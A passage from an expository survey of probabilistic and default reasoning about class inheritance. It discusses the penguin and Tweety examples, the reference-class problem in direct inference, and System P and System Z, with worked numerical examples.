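If the premise were that *all* birds have legs, penguins would certainly have legs too. *Nonmonotonic Probabilistic Reasoning under Variable-Strength Inheritance with Overriding* (Lukasiewicz, 2003) therefore splits inheritance into two properties that a notion of entailment may have. In both, φ* describes a subclass of φ, meaning that φ*⊃φ is true in every possible world.

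- **L-INH, inheritance of logical knowledge.** If the premises entail (ψ|φ)[c,c], where c is 0 or 1, then they entail (ψ|φ*)[c,c].
- **P-INH, inheritance of purely probabilistic knowledge.** If the premises entail (ψ|φ)[l,u], where [l,u] is any interval except [0,0], [1,1] and the empty interval [1,0], then they entail (ψ|φ*)[l,u].

Logical entailment has L-INH. If (ψ|φ)[1,1] is true in an interpretation, the worlds where φ is true and ψ is false have total weight 0. These include the worlds where φ* is true and ψ is false, which therefore also have total weight 0, so (ψ|φ*)[1,1] is true. The same argument works for [0,0] with ψ and ¬ψ exchanged.

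(Strictly speaking, the subclass in the bird example is "penguin and bird", because penguin⊃bird is a premise and not a truth of logic. This makes no difference to the probabilities, since the premise gives weight 0 to penguins that are not birds.)

Logical entailment does not have P-INH, as the countermodel shows. Even if 99.9999% of birds have legs, the lower bound for penguins is 0, because penguins might be the one bird in a million without legs. The bound jumps to 1 only when the premise is 100%. Rounding the premise up to 100% would restore inheritance, but it would also rule out legless birds, which anyone who wrote "at least 95%" presumably wanted to allow for.

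### Chains of rules

The step from penguins to birds to legs chains two rules, the first of which is certain. Logical entailment is no stronger when both rules are uncertain. Suppose that 90% of a firm's interns are under 25, and that 90% of its employees under 25 cycle to work. These figures do not determine what share of the interns cycle.

A firm may have ten interns, nine of them under 25, and 90 employees under 25, of whom 81 cycle. The nine who do not cycle may be exactly the nine young interns, and the tenth intern may not cycle either. Both premises are then true, but no intern cycles. Both can also be true if all ten interns cycle, so the tight interval is [0, 1].

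As with penguins, the missing information is how large the first class is. Let x be the probability of C given B, y the probability of B given A, and t the probability of A given "A or B". Gilio and colleagues derive this lower bound for C given A:

max(0, xy − (1 − t)(1 − x)/t)

In the firm, 91 people are interns or under 25, so t is 10/91. The product xy and the term subtracted from it are both 0.81, so the bound is 0. If interns made up half of that group, the bound would be 0.81 − 0.1 = 0.71. When the first rule is certain, y is 1 and the formula simplifies to 1 − (1 − x)/t, the same bound as in the penguin example. The chain in the previous section gave [0.25, 0.875] only because it included a premise in the other direction, that 80% of the cyclists are students. Without that premise, the interval would also have been [0, 1].

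Two strict rules do chain under logical entailment, so if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C. Coherence-based entailment, the version in de Finetti's tradition, is weaker and does not support even this inference. Gilio and colleagues point out that the probability of C given A can take any value even when both premises have probability 1. This happens because their approach allows conditioning on A when A has probability zero.

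Chaining becomes possible if A is itself a premise. *On Trivalent Logics, Compound Conditionals, and Probabilistic Deduction Theorems* (2023) proves this for conditionals in de Finetti's sense, and the numbers here illustrate it. If A is certain, then B has probability 0.9 and "B and C" has probability 0.81. C therefore has probability at least 0.81 and at most 0.91, since it may also be true where B is false. In classical logic, if A and some other premises entail C, then the other premises alone entail "if A, then C". This rule, the deduction theorem, fails for conditional probabilities, where assuming that everyone is an intern differs from asking about the interns.

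### The cost of many premises

Uncertainty also builds up when an argument has many premises, even if none of them is conditional. If ten statements each have probability 0.95, then by Suppes's theorem the uncertainty of their conjunction is at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the conjunction has probability at least 0.5.

Adams and Levine (1975) show in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that this limit can be reached if a valid argument needs all its premises. The conclusion's uncertainty can then equal the sum of the premises' uncertainties, or 1 if the sum is larger. For the ten statements, the worst case has ten worlds of weight 0.05, each with a different statement false, and one world of weight 0.5 where all the statements are true. With twenty statements, the worlds with a false statement can take up all the weight, so the conjunction can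 have probability 0. In general, if each premise has uncertainty ε, an argument that needs all its premises can guarantee its conclusion a positive probability only if it has fewer than 1/ε premises.

The lottery paradox is the standard illustration. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the statement that a given ticket will lose has probability 0.999 for every ticket, yet the conjunction of these statements is certainly false.

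Adams and Levine's remedy is redundancy. In their example, 629 of 1,000 people tell a telephone interviewer that they are Democrats. It would be unsafe to conclude that exactly 629 are Democrats, since every answer would have to be right. It is much safer to conclude that at least 600 are, because this holds even if 29 of the 629 answers are wrong. If each answer is wrong with probability 0.01, the expected number of wrong answers among the 629 is 6.29. If p is the probability that 30 or more are wrong, the expected number is at least 30p, so p is at most 6.29/30, or about 0.21. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats therefore has probability at least 0.79, however the errors are correlated.

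If the errors are independent, the probability of 30 or more is less than one in a billion. The gap between that figure and 0.21 is entirely due to assuming independence. Adams and Levine deliberately left this assumption out because they considered such assumptions "*inductive* in character" and wanted to know what followed by logic alone. They called an argument "deceptively deductive" if it is valid but gives no assurance that its conclusion is probable until one assumes independence.

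### More premises, narrower intervals

Logical entailment is monotonic, as Nilsson pointed out, so adding premises never invalidates an earlier conclusion. This is one advantage it has over methods that draw stronger conclusions from the same premises.

Grosof illustrates this with a man named Igor. When Igor has had more than three drinks, he gets into a bar fight with probability 0.6, and he has more than three drinks with probability 0.3. The probability that he does both is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so he fights with probability at least 0.18. The premises don't specify how often he fights when he has had three drinks or fewer. If he always does, his total probability of fighting is 0.18 + 0.7 = 0.88, so the tight interval is [0.18, 0.88].

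If we add the premise that Igor fights with probability 0.2 when he has *not* had more than three drinks, this case contributes 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the probability of a fight is exactly 0.32. The new answer is much more precise than the old one and consistent with it. Grosof describes both conclusions as "forced or determined by the given information".

In the Triton car example, anyone who assumes that Tritons break down as often as other Neptunes will put a Triton's probability of breaking down at 0.1. They have to withdraw that conclusion on learning that the true figure is 0.05. Someone who had concluded only that the probability lies in [0, 1] would not have to withdraw anything.

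Monotonicity is compatible with Gilio's finding that the intervals for conclusions widen in families of arguments with more and more premises. *Degradation in Probability Logic*, by Wallmann and Kleiter, studies such families and discusses this finding. The intervals widen because the conclusion changes along with the premises. If each statement has probability 0.95, the conjunction of two has the interval [0.9, 0.95] and the conjunction of ten has [0.5, 0.95], but the second conjunction is a much stronger statement. Adding the other eight premises leaves the interval for the conjunction of the first two at [0.9, 0.95].

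In the second case, we learn that Tweety is yellow, and the interval widens from [0.95, 1] to [0, 1]. The new information seems to make the answer worse because adding her colour to the condition changes the question from one about birds to one about yellow birds. The interval for birds is still [0.95, 1].

### A defence of the wide interval

A supporter of logical entailment can argue that [0, 1] is the right answer for penguins:

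1. For every value inside the tight interval, some probabilistic interpretation satisfies the premises and gives the conclusion that value.
2. Someone who has only the premises to go on cannot rule out any of these interpretations.
3. To assert a narrower interval is to rule out at least one of them.
4. So anyone who asserts a narrower interval relies on something besides the premises, either a further fact or an assumption.

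Step 1 is a mathematical result, and the table of two worlds proves the important part of it for penguins. Step 3 only restates the meaning of "narrower". A critic could dispute step 2 on the grounds that the proportion among birds is *evidence* about penguins, though not proof. Grosof offers two reasons of this kind for treating Tritons like other Neptunes. With no information to the contrary, the figure for the wider class is the best available estimate, and without evidence that being a Triton matters, one may presume that it doesn't. These are reasons for making an assumption, which step 4 allows, but they do not show that the premises exclude legless penguins. Wilbraham had made much the same point against Boole.

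The interval [0, 1] also understates what the premises imply. They still rule out some claims together, such as that penguins make up a fifth of all birds and that half of all penguins are legless. The interval for a single question shows only part of the information in the set of satisfying interpretations.

But the defence leaves the practical complaint untouched. A person who has to decide something about a penguin today, with no figures for penguins, gets the same answer from two sensible premises as from none. And the usual guess is a fairly good one. Suppose that we divide all birds into species. The species in which at least half the members are legless can contain at most 10% of all birds, because otherwise more than 5% of birds would be legless. Guessing that most members of a bird's species have legs is therefore right for at least 90% of birds. (It may still be wrong for most *species*,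 if there are many tiny legless ones.)

So the dispute is more about whether to add anything to logical entailment than about whether it is correct. Lukasiewicz mentions two existing additions. Bayesian networks, which diagram the direct dependencies among propositions, bring in independence assumptions, and maximum entropy selects a single distribution. He himself proposed adding inheritance.

### Why inheritance needs exceptions

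The simplest way to add inheritance would be to adopt P-INH as a further rule of inference. This does not work. Take the premise that at least 95% of birds have legs, and apply the rule to the subclass of birds without legs. It is a subclass by logic alone, since "bird and not legs" implies "bird". The rule then gives

(legs | bird ∧ ¬legs)[0.95,1],

which means that at least 95% of legless birds have legs. In product form this is

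0.95·Pr(bird ∧ ¬legs) ≤ Pr(legs ∧ bird ∧ ¬legs) = 0.

So Pr(bird ∧ ¬legs) must be 0, and every bird has legs. From "at least 95%" the rule has derived "all".

The proof works for any lower bound above 0, not just 0.95. If at least 1% of birds are yellow, the rule implies that all birds are yellow. Similarly, any upper bound below 1 implies that no birds fly. If at most 95% of birds fly, the rule implies that at most 95% of flying birds fly. But all flying birds fly, so there can't be any. If between 90% and 95% of birds fly, both arguments apply, so no bird is flightless and no bird flies, which means that birds have probability zero. The same reasoning implies that a coin that lands heads on half of its tosses can never be tossed.

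One might try to save the rule by banning subclasses that mention the property itself, such as "birds without legs". The penguin premises about flying show that this is not enough. Between 90% and 95% of birds fly, and at most 5% of penguins do. "Penguin" has no logical connection with "flies", but if penguins inherit the probability for birds, then

0.9·Pr(penguin) ≤ Pr(fly ∧ penguin) ≤ 0.05·Pr(penguin),

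and penguins have probability zero.

Constraining entailment, which adds "Tweety is a penguin" to the premises as a certainty, does satisfy P-INH but has the same problem. From the two premises about legs alone, it gives the desired interval [0.95, 1] for penguins. When the premises about flying are included, no interpretation satisfies all the premises, because Tweety would have to fly with probability both at least 0.9 and at most 0.05. The interval is then empty, even for whether she has legs. It is also empty for legless birds, so P-INH holds there only because every interval follows from inconsistent premises.

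Whether a subclass should inherit a probability therefore depends on the other premises. Suppose a method concludes that at least 95% of penguins have legs when the only premises are that penguins are birds and that at least 95% of birds have legs. We then add the premise that at most 10% of penguins have legs. All three premises can be true in a world with penguins, as the countermodel at the start shows. But if the method kept its earlier conclusion, at least 95% and at most 10% of penguins would have legs, so penguins would again be impossible. The method must withdraw that conclusion, even though the original premises haven't changed. Any method that passes probabilities down to subclasses but allows exceptional ones must therefore be nonmonotonic, and the probabilities it passes down must be defeasible, meaning that they can be withdrawn when more specific information conflicts with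 them.

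## Inheriting a probability from a reference class

Long before probabilistic logic existed, people used classes to assign probabilities to their members, and withdrew those probabilities when better information arrived. Insurers, for example, have accident figures for whole classes of drivers but must set a price for each driver. Philosophers call the step from a frequency in a class to a probability for one of its members *direct inference*. The class that supplies the frequency is the reference class.

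### The narrowest class

Everyone belongs to many classes, and their frequencies usually differ. In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using "the narrowest reference class for which suitable statistics can be compiled". Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, divides this advice into two rules:

- If an individual c belongs to a class R, and a proportion u of R has the property T, we have a reason to give "c has T" the probability u.
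- We lose that reason if we know that c also belongs to a subclass of R in which the proportion is not u.

Thorn gives the example of a dachshund called Flint. If 40% of dogs live for at least twelve years, but 70% of dachshunds do, the probability that Flint will is 0.7. The figure for dogs alone would support 0.4, but the figure for dachshunds defeats it. Lukasiewicz called this pattern "inheritance with overriding", a phrase from object-oriented programming, where a class inherits the features of its parent class except those it redefines.

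Most people find the preference for narrower classes obvious, but it can also be justified. Thorn argues in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* that when the available frequencies are exact numbers, this policy produces the most accurate probabilities by any proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which forecasters get the best average score by stating the true frequency. One such rule is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Giving every dachshund a probability of 0.7, the frequency among dachshunds, produces an average error of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while giving them all 0.4, the frequency among dogs, produces an average error of 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.3.

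### When a wider class has better figures

Reichenbach did not define "suitable statistics", and his advice is useless without a definition. The narrowest class that contains Tweety contains only Tweety. The proportion of that class that flies is either 0 or 1, and anyone who knew which would already know whether Tweety flies and would not need direct inference.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg dealt with this by letting statistics be intervals. Loui (1986), in *Computing Reference Classes*, describes his rules and an early program that applied them. Two statistics disagree if neither interval contains the other. The rules are then:

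- If the statistics disagree and one class is part of the other, use the narrower class.
- If they disagree and neither class is part of the other, use neither.
- If one interval contains the other, use the more precise interval, even if it comes from the wider class.

For example, suppose a baseball team wins between 40% and 80% of its home games, but between 10% and 60% of the home games in which a certain pitcher and a certain batter play. For a home game with both players, the probability of a win comes from the narrower class and is [0.1, 0.6]. The class that contains only Tweety has the interval [0, 1], which never displaces another interval because it contains all of them.

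The magpie example in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) shows what the rule about precision adds. In the example, between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, at most 99% of magpies do, and Tweety is a magpie. The narrowest class gives [0, 0.99] for the probability that Tweety chirps. Had the upper limit been 1, everyone would have ignored the figure for magpies as empty and used the figure for birds. It seems wrong for a difference of 0.01 to matter so much, since nothing in the premises suggests that magpies chirp more or less often than other birds. Kyburg's rule gives [0.7, 0.8] in both cases.

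But his rule has a similar jump elsewhere. If we know only that at least 70% of magpies chirp, their interval is [0.7, 1]. This contains [0.7, 0.8], which is therefore the answer. If we know that at least 71% of magpies chirp, neither interval contains the other, and the answer becomes [0.71, 1]. Raising the lower limit for magpies by 0.01 raises the upper limit of the answer by 0.2. Wallmann also argues in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision* that Kyburg and Choh Man Teng's later version of this rule leads to unreasonable probabilities.

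Thorn gives a different kind of counterexample. Of all the balls in urns made by the ACME company, 51% are red. A ball b is in an ACME urn that holds 100 balls, so the probability that b is red is 0.51. We then learn that exactly 49 of the balls in this urn are white. At most 51 can be red, so the interval for the proportion of red balls in the urn is [0, 0.51]. This interval contains 0.51, so Kyburg's rule leaves the probability unchanged. But 0.51 is now the highest possible value, and it is correct only if every non-white ball is red.

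Thorn's remedy is to compare what we know about the urn with what we would know about an arbitrary set of 100 balls from ACME urns. We could not be certain that such a set had no more than 51 red balls, but we are certain of this for b's urn. The urn is therefore exceptional, and the figure for ACME balls in general no longer applies to b.

In *Direct Inference from Imprecise Frequencies*, Thorn argues that even minimal information about the frequency in a narrower class defeats an inference from a wider one, unless someone has contrived the narrower class to give a particular answer. By that standard, "at most 99% of magpies chirp" may stop magpies from inheriting the figure for birds. So [0.7, 0.8] is disputed, although much of the later literature treats it as the desired answer.

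### Classes that overlap

Preferring the narrower class cannot settle a conflict between classes that overlap when neither contains the other. In *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge*, Kyburg (1988) gives a numerical version of the standard Nixon diamond puzzle. Someone is both a Quaker and a Republican, and 90% of Quakers are pacifists but only 20% of Republicans are. The proportion of pacifists among Republican Quakers could be anything from 0 to 1, and Kyburg accepts that conflicting information can leave us ignorant. Reichenbach also advised making no judgement in such cases.

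Bacchus and his colleagues think it inappropriate to give up in such cases, because someone with conflicting information still needs guidance. In their example, Fred has high cholesterol, and 15% of people with high cholesterol get heart disease, so his probability of getting it is 0.15. We then learn that he smokes heavily and that 9% of heavy smokers get heart disease. According to Bacchus and his colleagues, Kyburg's system now gives the interval [0, 1], which no longer tells us anything about Fred's probability, even though we have learned another relevant fact.

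One reply is to use the range between the two figures, here [0.09, 0.15]. Thorn finds this reasonable when we have no other relevant frequencies. But Pollock points out that two pieces of evidence can reinforce each other. If a patient tests positive for a rare disease on two unrelated tests, the disease should be more probable than either result alone would make it.

Pollock therefore proposes a formula that also uses the base rate a, the frequency in the general population. If the frequencies in the two classes are r and s, the expected frequency among people who belong to both is

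rs(1 − a) / (rs + a(1 − r − s)).

One can derive this by assuming that membership of one class is independent of membership of the other, both among people who have the disease and among those who do not. With r = 0.15 and s = 0.09, the answers for Fred are:

| Base rate of heart disease | Probability for Fred |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 |

If the disease is rare in the general population, both facts about Fred are evidence for it, and his risk is higher than either figure, but if half of all people get it, both are evidence against it. The range [0.09, 0.15] contains the right answer only for some base rates, and we cannot tell from the two class frequencies whether the actual base rate is one of them.

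Loui also found a way to get a number from Kyburg's system. He forms pairs with one member from each class, keeps only the pairs in which both members have the property or both lack it, and uses the proportion of these in which both have it. For frequencies x and y this is xy/(1 − x − y + 2xy), which is Pollock's formula with a base rate of one half. For Fred it gives 0.02, a poor estimate if heart disease is uncommon. Loui allows this figure only if it does not conflict with anything known about people who belong to both classes.

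In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Thorn argues that informative answers are often available when two reference classes overlap, because one can usually make a reasonable direct inference from a class more specific than either.

Kyburg recognised two grounds besides narrowness for preferring one statistic to another. One is that a larger sample displaces a smaller sample that is part of it, and the other is how the individual was selected. In an example of the second, half of the 100 balls in a room are black. Nine urns contain four black balls and one white ball each, and a tenth contains the other 55 balls, 14 of them black. If someone picks an urn at random and then a ball at random from it, the probability of black is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 14/55, or about 0.745. The overall proportion of 0.5 is irrelevant because each ball in a small urn is far more likely to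 be picked than each ball in the large one.

### Gerrymandered classes

If any set can be a reference class, one can construct a narrow class to support almost any conclusion. Suppose that 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and that Eric has jaundice. Eric also belongs to the class that consists of himself and all the jaundiced patients who do *not* have hepatitis. This class is narrower than the class of jaundiced patients, and the proportion of its members with hepatitis is close to 0. According to Thorn, Kyburg was the first to notice this problem, in 1961.

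Kyburg and Pollock excluded such classes by restricting which properties may define a reference class. In particular, they excluded classes formed by joining two others with "or". Bacchus and his colleagues reply that this restriction can discard useful information. Their example is Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder found in babies from two populations, Jews of eastern European descent and French Canadians from a certain area. If we know only that 2% of babies in the two populations combined have the disease, the class we need is defined by an "or".

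But we can't allow every such class either. In an example that Thorn adapts from Pollock, at least 90% of birds can fly, and there are at least ten times as many birds as sea tortoises, so at least 9/11 of creatures that are birds *or* sea tortoises can fly. If we don't know what share of sea tortoises can fly, we would infer from this class that a sea tortoise called Herman probably can.

Thorn handles Herman by looking at what remains of the combined class without the sea tortoises, namely the birds. We know more about the birds than we would about the remainder if we had removed an arbitrary set of the same size. This makes the sea tortoises exceptional, so the figure for the combined class does not apply to them. For classes like Eric's, Thorn proposes a test of relevance. We can work out the proportion with hepatitis in Eric's class only by treating him separately from its other members.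 Direct inference presupposes that nothing relevant distinguishes the individual from the other members, so such a proportion cannot support a direct inference. The Tay-Sachs figure passes the test if it comes from an ordinary survey of both populations.

These repairs do not answer a more general objection from Bacchus and his colleagues. A single reference class captures only part of what we know, and sometimes the rest matters too. Their own method, random worlds, described in a later section, uses all the information at once. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that giving up frequencies does not avoid the problem, because the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations of probability either face versions of it or fail to explain why probability should guide our decisions.

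### Inheritance as assumed independence

Pollock and Grosof also consider inferences from a class to a subclass rather than to an individual, which the question about penguins' legs requires. Pollock gives the example of 20-year-old male drivers in Maryland, who have an accident within a year with probability 0.07. If we add that a driver's girlfriend is called Martha, we still expect 0.07. Pollock's rule is that if A has probability r given B, we should expect it to have probability r given "B and C" as well, unless we have information to the contrary, such as a different known frequency in an intermediate class.

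This rule is equivalent to assuming independence by default. By the definition of conditional probability,

Pr(A∧C|B) = Pr(A|B∧C)·Pr(C|B).

A and C are independent given B if Pr(A∧C|B) = Pr(A|B)·Pr(C|B). If Pr(C|B) is above zero, this happens exactly when Pr(A|B∧C) = Pr(A|B), so that A has the same probability in the subclass B∧C as in the class B. People who routinely assume independence when they see no connection between two properties are therefore committed to inheritance.

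Pollock supports his rule with a theorem about finite sets. As a set grows, the proportion of its subsets in which a property is about as common as in the whole set approaches 1. For example, if 95% of a million birds have legs, then in more than 99% of the possible groups of 1,000 of those birds, between 93% and 97% have legs. The theorem is a good argument for inheritance by an arbitrary group, but a weaker one for classes that we have words for, such as "penguin", since we often name a class because its members differ from others.

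Grosof used the same equivalence to define default inheritance within probabilistic logic. In his car example, Tritons by default inherit the 0.1 breakdown rate of all Neptunes. This amounts to assuming that breaking down and being a Triton are independent among Neptunes. If 30% of Neptunes are Tritons, then 3% of all Neptunes should be Tritons that break down.

We then learn that only 5% of Tritons break down. The true share is therefore 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5%, the independence assumption is false, and the default lapses. For Triton station wagons, there are now two possible assumptions:

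- Among Neptunes, breaking down is independent of being a Triton station wagon. The probability is then 0.1.
- Among Tritons, breaking down is independent of being a station wagon. The probability is then 0.05.

They cannot both be true. Grosof gives priority to the assumption about the more specific class, so Triton station wagons inherit 0.05. When classes form a chain, his general principle is to inherit from the most specific class with a known value.

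Because the premises override Grosof's defaults, the defaults avoid the contradictions that unrestricted inheritance produced. Legless birds do not inherit a 0.95 probability of having legs, because having legs and lacking them cannot be independent when some birds have legs and others don't. A default can also fail because of information about a different subclass. If Tritons are 30% of Neptunes and break down only 5% of the time, the other models must average (0.1 − 0.015)/0.7, or about 0.121, for the overall rate to be 0.1, so they cannot inherit 0.1 as a group either.

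Grosof sketched how to express these priorities in circumscription, a logic for default reasoning, but did not prove that the sketch works. He also did not settle which independence assumptions to make, though he warned that making every possible one is often undesirable.

### Adding the class as a certainty

Constraining entailment is a simpler way to obtain inheritance, and it requires no choice between classes. It treats φ as certain, so the premises entail (ψ|φ)[l,u] if Pr(ψ) lies between l and u in every probabilistic interpretation that satisfies them and has Pr(φ) = 1. Logical entailment instead requires Pr(ψ|φ) to lie between l and u in every satisfying interpretation where Pr(φ) > 0.

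When Pr(φ) is 1, conditioning on φ changes nothing. The interpretations that matter for constraining are therefore a subset of those that matter for conditioning, so constraining never gives a wider interval. In the penguin example, constraining requires Pr(penguin) to be 1, which excludes the interpretation where the legless penguins made up 5% of all birds. All the weight is then on penguins, which are birds, so at least 95% of it must be on birds with legs. The probability that penguins have legs is therefore in [0.95, 1].

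This works because the premise about birds has changed meaning. As a statement about proportions, it allows penguins to be an exception. Once penguins are the only birds with nonzero probability, the premise applies directly to them. Lukasiewicz describes the new reading as "φ implies that ψ holds with a probability between l and u".

Constraining entailment applies the figures for all classes at once and discards none. The magpie example shows how this differs from Kyburg's rules. In each row of the table, between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, and only the premise about magpies varies.

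| Premise about magpies | Conditioning | Kyburg's rules | Constraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [0, 0.99] | [0, 0.99] | [0.7, 0.8] | [0.7, 0.8] |
| [0.75, 0.95] | [0.75, 0.95] | [0.75, 0.95] | [0.75, 0.8] |
| [0.85, 0.95] | [0.85, 0.95] | [0.85, 0.95] | empty |

In the last row, magpies chirp more often than most birds. Conditioning and Kyburg's rules both allow this. Under constraining, no interpretation in which Tweety is certainly a magpie satisfies the premises, because the probability that she chirps would have to be both at most 0.8 and at least 0.85.

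The same thing happens with penguins once the premises include that 90% to 95% of birds fly and at most 5% of penguins do. The interval is then empty for every question about penguins, including whether they have legs. Rules unrelated to birds are also affected. In another example from Lukasiewicz, yellow things are easy to see with probability at least 0.95, but constraining entailment still gives the empty interval for whether a yellow penguin is easy to see.

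Constraining does have one advantage in that it can use uncertain information about an individual. Suppose we add to the premises about flying that Tweety is a bird with probability at least 0.9 and a penguin with probability at least 0.1. At least 9.5% of the total weight is then on flightless penguins. Since at most 10% of the weight on birds can be on flightless ones, Tweety must be a bird with probability at least 0.95. She therefore flies with probability at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Subtracting the weight on flightless penguins gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.095 = 0.905. But if we raise the probability that she is a penguin to 0.9, the premises contradict each other again.

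Like logical entailment, constraining entailment is monotonic, so more information about Tweety cannot remove such a contradiction. Penguins inherit the interval for birds, and new premises can narrow that interval but cannot override it with a different one.

Lukasiewicz concluded that conditioning is "too weak" and constraining "too strong", and that a useful notion of entailment should lie between them. He kept constraining but dropped some premises when they conflict. Without the premise that 90% to 95% of birds fly, Tweety the penguin flies with a probability in [0, 0.05] and has legs with a probability in [0.95, 1], as most people would expect. However, dropping the premise about flying penguins instead would also remove the contradiction, and Tweety would then fly with a probability of at least 0.9. The method therefore needs a principled way to decide which premises to drop.

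## Default reasoning from rules without numbers

In the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers studied the same problem, which premises to drop when they conflict, using rules that contain no numbers. "Birds normally fly" is such a rule. It is a default, so it allows exceptions and gives way to more specific information. The notation A ⇒ B stands for the default "if A, then normally B". One strict rule and three defaults are enough to show how the main systems work:

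- All penguins are birds (strict).
- bird ⇒ fly
- bird ⇒ legs
- penguin ⇒ ¬fly

A system of default reasoning determines which other defaults follow from such a list.

### System P

In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990) looked for the rules of inference that every sensible system of default reasoning should obey. Their System P consists of six such rules.

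| Rule | What it allows | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reflexivity | A ⇒ A always holds. | Birds are normally birds. |
| Left Logical Equivalence | If A and B are logically equivalent, A ⇒ C gives B ⇒ C. | If small red cars normally sell well, so do red small cars. |
| Right Weakening | If B logically implies C, A ⇒ B gives A ⇒ C. | If birds normally fly and sing, they normally fly. |
| And | A ⇒ B and A ⇒ C give A ⇒ B∧C. | If birds normally fly, and birds normally sing, then birds normally do both. |
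| Or | A ⇒ C and B ⇒ C give A∨B ⇒ C. | If a party is normally great when John comes, and also when Cathy comes, it is normally great when at least one of them comes. |
| Cautious Monotonicity | A ⇒ B and A ⇒ C give A∧B ⇒ C. | If we expect rain tonight, and expect the horse Fireball to win tomorrow, we expect Fireball to win even if it rains. |

The last two examples come from Kraus and colleagues. Cautious Monotonicity is weaker than ordinary monotonicity because it applies only when we add facts we already expected.

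Whether the Or rule holds depends on what a default means. Suppose A ⇒ C meant "if A is *all I know*, it is reasonable to suppose C". I normally have no idea whether my neighbour is at home, so if I knew that he was in, or knew that he was out, something unusual would have happened. But I always know that he is either in or out, and that doesn't suggest anything unusual, so Or would fail. Kraus and colleagues reply that this reading adds an unstated "I know that" to the condition. Once we write those words out, Or no longer applies to the example.

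The semantics of System P resembles logical entailment but uses orderings instead of probability distributions. A preferential model orders possible situations by how normal they are, and A ⇒ B holds in it if B is true in all the most normal situations where A is true. A default follows from others by the six rules exactly when it holds in every preferential model where the others hold.

### Defaults as near-certainties

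System P's rules And and Cautious Monotonicity can fail if "normally" means "with probability at least 0.9". Suppose that 80 of 100 birds both fly and sing, ten only fly, and ten only sing. Then 90% fly and 90% sing, but only 80% do both, so And fails. Of the 90 birds that sing, 80 fly, which is about 89%, so Cautious Monotonicity fails too.

In a 1975 book, Ernest Adams proposed a reading without a fixed threshold. Premises entail A ⇒ B if we can make the conditional probability of B given A as close to 1 as we like by making the premises' conditional probabilities close enough to 1. More exactly, for every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that, whenever every premise's conditional probability is at least 1 − δ, the conclusion's is at least 1 − ε. Adams considered only distributions that give every condition a positive probability, so he needed no clause for conditions with probability zero.

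Cautious Monotonicity passes this test. If B and C each have probability at least 1 − δ given A, then ¬C has probability at most δ given A. The probability of ¬C given A∧B is therefore at most δ/(1 − δ), which approaches 0 as δ does.

Lehmann and Magidor (1992), in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, give a new proof of Adams's result that his entailment and System P agree for every finite, consistent set of defaults. (A later section covers a further equivalence, with coherence-based entailment.)

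### Why System P is cautious

In System P, "red birds normally fly" does not follow from "birds normally fly". The reason is the same as for the legless penguins under logical entailment. Red birds may be the rare exceptions, no matter how close to 1 the probability is that a bird flies.

System P handles the conflict about penguins correctly. It allows the inference that birds that are penguins normally do not fly, but not that penguins fly. It also allows the inference that birds are normally not penguins, because birds normally fly and birds that are penguins normally do not.

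Lehmann and Magidor wanted a system that also obeys a seventh rule, Rational Monotonicity:

If A ⇒ C follows and A ⇒ ¬B does not, then A∧B ⇒ C follows.

We should give up a conclusion only when we learn something we expected to be false. For example, if birds normally fly, then red birds normally fly, unless birds are normally not red.

Unlike the rules of System P, this rule depends on a default *not* following, so it does not determine a unique set of conclusions. We could obey it by concluding that red birds fly, or by concluding, without justification, that birds are normally not red. Lehmann and Magidor proved that the conclusions shared by all the sets that contain the premises and obey all seven rules are just those of System P. To draw more conclusions than System P does, a system has to choose one of these sets.

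### System Z

Judea Pearl's System Z (1990) in effect assumes that every world is as normal as the rules allow. It starts by ranking the defaults. A world violates the default A ⇒ B if A is true in it and B is false. A set of defaults *tolerates* A ⇒ B if A and B are both true in some world that obeys the strict rules and violates no default in the set.

**Step 1** is to find the defaults that the whole list tolerates. A bird that flies, has legs and is not a penguin violates none of the defaults, so the list tolerates bird ⇒ fly and bird ⇒ legs. It does not tolerate penguin ⇒ ¬fly, because every flightless penguin is a flightless bird and so violates bird ⇒ fly. The two defaults about birds get rank 0.

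**Step 2** is to remove those defaults and repeat the test. Only penguin ⇒ ¬fly is left. A flightless penguin does not violate it, so it gets rank 1. With longer lists, the process continues until every default has a rank. If the remaining defaults tolerate none among them, the list is inconsistent, as with bird ⇒ fly and bird ⇒ ¬fly.

The result is the ordered partition

({bird ⇒ fly, bird ⇒ legs}, {penguin ⇒ ¬fly}).

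The default about penguins gets a higher rank because it conflicts with a default about a wider class, so nobody has to specify that it takes priority.

**Step 3** ranks the worlds. A world that violates no default has rank 0. Any other world's rank is 1 plus the highest rank among the defaults it violates. The strict rule excludes penguins that are not birds, which leaves twelve worlds. Lexicographic entailment, described below, uses the last column.

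| World | Defaults it violates | Rank in System Z | Violations at rank 1, rank 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not a bird (four worlds) | none | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Other bird, flies, has legs | none | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Other bird, flies, no legs | bird ⇒ legs | 1 | 0, 1 |
| Other bird, flightless, has legs | bird ⇒ fly | 1 | 0, 1 |
| Other bird, flightless, no legs | bird ⇒ fly, bird ⇒ legs | 1 | 0, 2 |
| Penguin, flightless, has legs | bird ⇒ fly | 1 | 0, 1 |
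| Penguin, flightless, no legs | bird ⇒ fly, bird ⇒ legs | 1 | 0, 2 |
| Penguin, flies, has legs | penguin ⇒ ¬fly | 2 | 1, 0 |
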